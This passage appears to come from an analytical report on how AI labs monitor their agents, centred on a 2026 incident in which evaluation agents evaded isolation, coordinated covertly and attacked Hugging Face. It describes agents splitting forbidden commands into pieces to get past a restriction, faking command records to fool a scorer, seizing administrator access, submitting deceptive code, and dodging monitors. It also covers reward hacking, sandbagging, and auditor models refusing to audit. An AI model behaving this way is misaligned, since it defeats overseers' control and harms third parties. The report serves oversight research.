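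In five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, and many of those came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming against the company.

Even if there were only 20 million sessions and each took five minutes to read, reading them all would have taken about 1,900 people working full time for the five months. Reviewing the 1,000 alerts, at an hour each, would have taken one person slightly more than five months. This is a fairly clear case of automated monitoring adding to human review, because the monitor led people to review a little material that they would otherwise not have seen.

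One flagged case shows why it matters to review the whole record. An agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and built a forbidden command in small pieces so that no single step looked bad. It eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. Investigators found that OpenAI's own instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour. They rewrote the instructions, which made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

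### Judging the monitor by what employees noticed

OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor works is that it flagged every session that employees had separately reported, as well as some that nobody had reported. This is a weak test because employees report what they happen to notice, which is probably the most conspicuous misbehaviour. A monitor could catch all of that while missing most of the rest. IT Brief UK also doesn't give the number of reports. If there were ten, a monitor that catches only three-quarters of such cases would still have a 6% chance of catching all ten.

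OpenAI had tried a harder test, using behaviour designed to escape notice. In it, an agent attempts to sabotage a code change, and the company's latest monitor caught every attempt. But OpenAI said the test was easier than real work in several ways, and that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

One reason to worry less about evasion is that an agent would first have to work out how to fool the monitor, and at present it would probably do so in its written reasoning, which the monitor can see. In the July incident described below, some agents tried hard to falsify the record of their commands but were open about it in their reasoning. This reason will no longer hold if future models learn to keep such plans out of what they write.

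Employees' reports could also become a less useful standard for judging the monitor over time. Someone who knows that a monitor examines every session has less reason to report a strange one. If employees reported fewer sessions, the monitor could more easily flag all the ones they did report, and OpenAI would lose its only routine human check on what the monitor misses.

### Why nobody reads the unflagged sessions

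OpenAI shows human reviewers only the sessions that look problematic, not a random sample of the rest. The company says this protects its staff's privacy.

Sampling would also be much less productive here than in a team's code review. If the monitor missed as many problems as it flagged, 1,000 in 20 million sessions, someone who read 1,000 unflagged sessions at random would have about a 5% chance of finding one. Finding ten would mean reading about 200,000 sessions, which would take 19 people five months of full-time work. OpenAI could afford that, but those people would be reading many of their colleagues' harmless conversations. Planting realistic misbehaviour to test the monitor would be cheaper and less intrusive.

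In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) recommend that companies match monitoring to the risk of each use. An agent that summarises meetings needs less monitoring than one that checks loan applications. They cite computer security, where companies long ago stopped examining all network traffic and now record only a sample, such as one packet in every 1,000. Focusing on risk could also make human sampling worthwhile, because serious problems should turn up more often in a random sample drawn only from agents with access to safeguards or live systems.

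Srikumar and Nguyen also stress that somebody still has to judge each alert, often with knowledge of the field the agent is working in. Security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, close to the 50 or so transcripts a week that reach a person at Anthropic. Reviewers don't seem to be in danger of overload at that rate, but the earlier automated steps could have discarded something important.

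### The evaluations that the monitor did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

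OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that before the incident, chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its major training runs and a "significant majority" of internal coding use. Neither these monitors nor auto-review ran on these evaluations. The March figure of more than 99.9% coverage therefore applied to coding traffic, not to everything OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off other safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, so these agents needed more monitoring than the coding agents but got less.

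People and ordinary security tools noticed signs of trouble several times, as OpenAI's technical report describes.

| Date in 2026 | Who or what noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the board's existence or significance |
| June 27 | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
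| July 5 | Monitoring systems raised an alert after Artifactory failed | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual use of Artifactory credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

By then, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion on its own, and it disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights the June 27 decision, two weeks before the attack.

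OpenAI says that the monitor it had in place by August would have caught the relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company calculated this after studying the incident and tuning its monitors to find this kind of behaviour. Küsters objects in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting a problem in one agent's record is different from having alerts that work across millions of records. To answer this objection, OpenAI would need to show how many other alerts its staff would have received in the same week.

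An earlier alert might not have helped. On June 27 an automated tool worked, and people investigated and correctly identified the source, but they let the run continue. In the detection formula, this failure counts against c, the share of correct flags that people uphold, which monitoring more agents would not raise.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a problem

OpenAI changed both what it monitors and how it responds. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For models in the class of Sol's successor, Astra, it requires this monitoring for all tool use.

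For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and they have the authority to end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this new rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed a reason to let the run continue, rather than a reason to stop it, if the system had classed the alert as severe.

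The new arrangement is also better suited to long runs. The March monitor examined sessions only after they had ended, but some of the ExploitGym agents ran for days, so an alert at the end would have come too late. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something. With another 30 minutes for investigation, about an hour could pass between detection and a pause. That is fast for a human process, but agents can do a lot in an hour. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

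This kind of rule depends on false alarms being rare. Staff who get one severe alert a month will probably investigate it properly. If they get five a night, they may learn to find a quick reason to dismiss each one as false, much as developers learn to click through permission prompts.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when paged staff don't respond, and it eventually aims to have severe problems trigger a shutdown without any human decision. That would replace a human check, since a person now decides whether to stop. The change may still be worthwhile, because stopping an evaluation by mistake wastes computing time, which is less harmful than the attack on another company that happened when one was mistakenly left running. The case for automatic shutdown would be weaker for an agent that keeps a hospital's systems running.

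*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes in general terms how an AI lab monitors its coding agents. The lab combines monitoring during the work with later examination by a more capable model, automated code review, and blocking of actions in its most autonomous uses. The monitoring has known gaps, and the lab has not fully fixed some known ways to disable or evade it.

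### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

After the incident, OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of three people who spent six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (short pieces of text).

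If a typical transcript contained two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, three people reading for ten hours a day would have finished roughly two of the 1,300 transcripts. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of other agents. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

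With AI's help, the investigators could reconstruct how about 1,200 agents had found one another and how 700 of them came to join the attack. METR says a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. But the AI's reports came to well over 1,000 pages, and people could check only some of them. The investigators write that they had to defer to their analysis agents "to a substantial extent in practice".

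One reason METR gives for doubting the results is that the agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain, and thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

Another concern is bias, because Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face, with a description that made it look innocent. The analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Both analysis agents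 were too lenient, and a person had to catch the error.

METR also could not rule out that Sol had lied. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on Sol, so the investigators were using Sol to examine misconduct that other copies of it had taken part in. They saw no specific sign of lying but weren't confident they would have detected it.

The records were not entirely reliable, because at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained commands or results that an agent had faked. The agents did this to deceive an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but more skilful forgeries would have been harder to find. The automated search for faked commands also missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board.

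The investigators' own review was most useful when they worked from random samples. To check whether their transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Reviewing a random sample for a few hours can support a claim about the whole set, unlike reviewing the most interesting excerpts for the same time when an AI has chosen them.

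### How well AI models audit agents' records

Hall and Thompson (2026) followed up on METR's doubts in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, testing AI auditors on an existing METR collection of records from AI agents that had worked on benchmark tasks. In 2025, human reviewers had labelled some of these records for misbehaviour, and Hall and Thompson compared the auditors' results with those labels. They retested two of the models from METR's original test and added newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

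The auditors looked for two main kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to get a better score. In one record, an agent edited the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass, and all the auditors caught it. Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. Researchers typically produce examples of sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage a task and then removing the instruction from its written reasoning.

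With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. These rates are high compared with those of the human reviewers in this report, but the test uses human labels to define misbehaviour. A subtle case that both the reviewers and the auditors missed would count as harmless.

A false alarm rate of 5% is also far too high for a company with millions of records. Across 20 million sessions it would produce a million false alarms, and at ten minutes each, checking them would occupy about 190 people full time for five months. OpenAI's monitor sent people about 1,000 moderate alerts over that period. Even if every one had been false, its false alarm rate for such alerts would have been at most 0.005%, a thousand times lower. We therefore can't use the 80% detection rate to estimate how much a monitor as selective as OpenAI's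 catches. Hall and Thompson found that catching more of the real problems meant accepting more false alarms, so the detection rate at OpenAI's setting could be much lower.

A company can reduce the work for human reviewers by having a second AI model re-examine what the first one flags, as Anthropic does. This second check is less useful if the two models are alike. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can fairly audit another from the same company.

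They conclude that the models they tested aren't a feasible solution where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but that they are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. The second claim is right for common behaviour. If an auditor's detection and false alarm rates are known, the true share of bad records is

(share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

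If an auditor catches 80% of bad records and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, then flagging 35% of all records implies that 40% are bad. If the false alarm rate were really 6%, the estimate would be 39%, so a small error in that rate hardly matters. But if the auditor flags only 5.75% of records, the estimate is that 1% are bad, and a false alarm rate of 5.75% would account for every flag. The estimate would therefore be nearly worthless for the rare, severe behaviour that worries AI companies most.

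Trends are easier to measure, because a steady false alarm rate can't produce a rise. After the July incident, OpenAI ran monitors over the records of a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible for it. The results showed that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more frequent as training went on. Nobody was reading those records at the time, and a chart of the trend could have prompted someone to start.

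Hall and Thompson also found that two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the auditing at all. Different instructions might have changed this, but a company that upgrades its monitor to a new model needs to check that the new model still does the job.

### Google DeepMind's plan

Google DeepMind has published a plan for monitoring agents in its research organisation. Kahn (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* that the company also hopes to use the plan to help other labs. The *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) starts with inexpensive measures for current models, such as monitoring chain of thought and sending alerts after the fact. For more capable models, it adds real-time access controls, detection of unusual patterns across whole systems, monitoring of a model's internal activity, and the means to shut agents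 down.

The plan ties these steps to how well agents can evade detection and carry out attacks. This is a sensible way to decide when more monitoring is needed, but it requires measuring what the monitors miss, which OpenAI found difficult. The plan also changes what people do. Someone reviewing an alert after the fact can spend an afternoon on it, but a control that blocks access in real time has to act before anyone has read anything. People can set its rules and review its decisions, but they can't make most of those decisions themselves.

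The Decoder's *Google DeepMind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* reports that DeepMind's prototype monitor reviewed a million coding tasks and found agents that were overzealous, not malicious. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about its own agents in March. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both companies relied on monitors to find the evidence. A careful, malicious agent would be the hardest kind to find, so the result is only as strong as the tests of whether the monitor could have found one.

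### What outsiders can't yet judge

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes handoff as a process in which companies delegate more and more AI research to internal agents, until no human direction, execution, review or authorisation remains. The figures above can't show how far any company has gone in this process. We know roughly how many alerts reached people at OpenAI and Anthropic over particular periods. To tell whether human review is growing or shrinking, we would also need to know how many hours people spent on those alerts, how often they stopped an agent, and how both numbers changed as the agents did more work.

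OpenAI's August post explains in more detail than its March account who may stop a run and when. It doesn't include how many alerts the extended monitoring produces, how many people are available to answer them, or whether anyone reads a sample of the records that raise no alert. Anthropic's figure of about 50 transcripts a week doesn't show what people did with those transcripts.

European law may not fill the gap. Küsters thinks the Hugging Face incident probably fell outside the reporting duties of the EU's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Outside assessment is more promising. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. An assessor with that access could ask each company for the same few numbers every year and plant some misbehaviour to see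 whether a person stops it.
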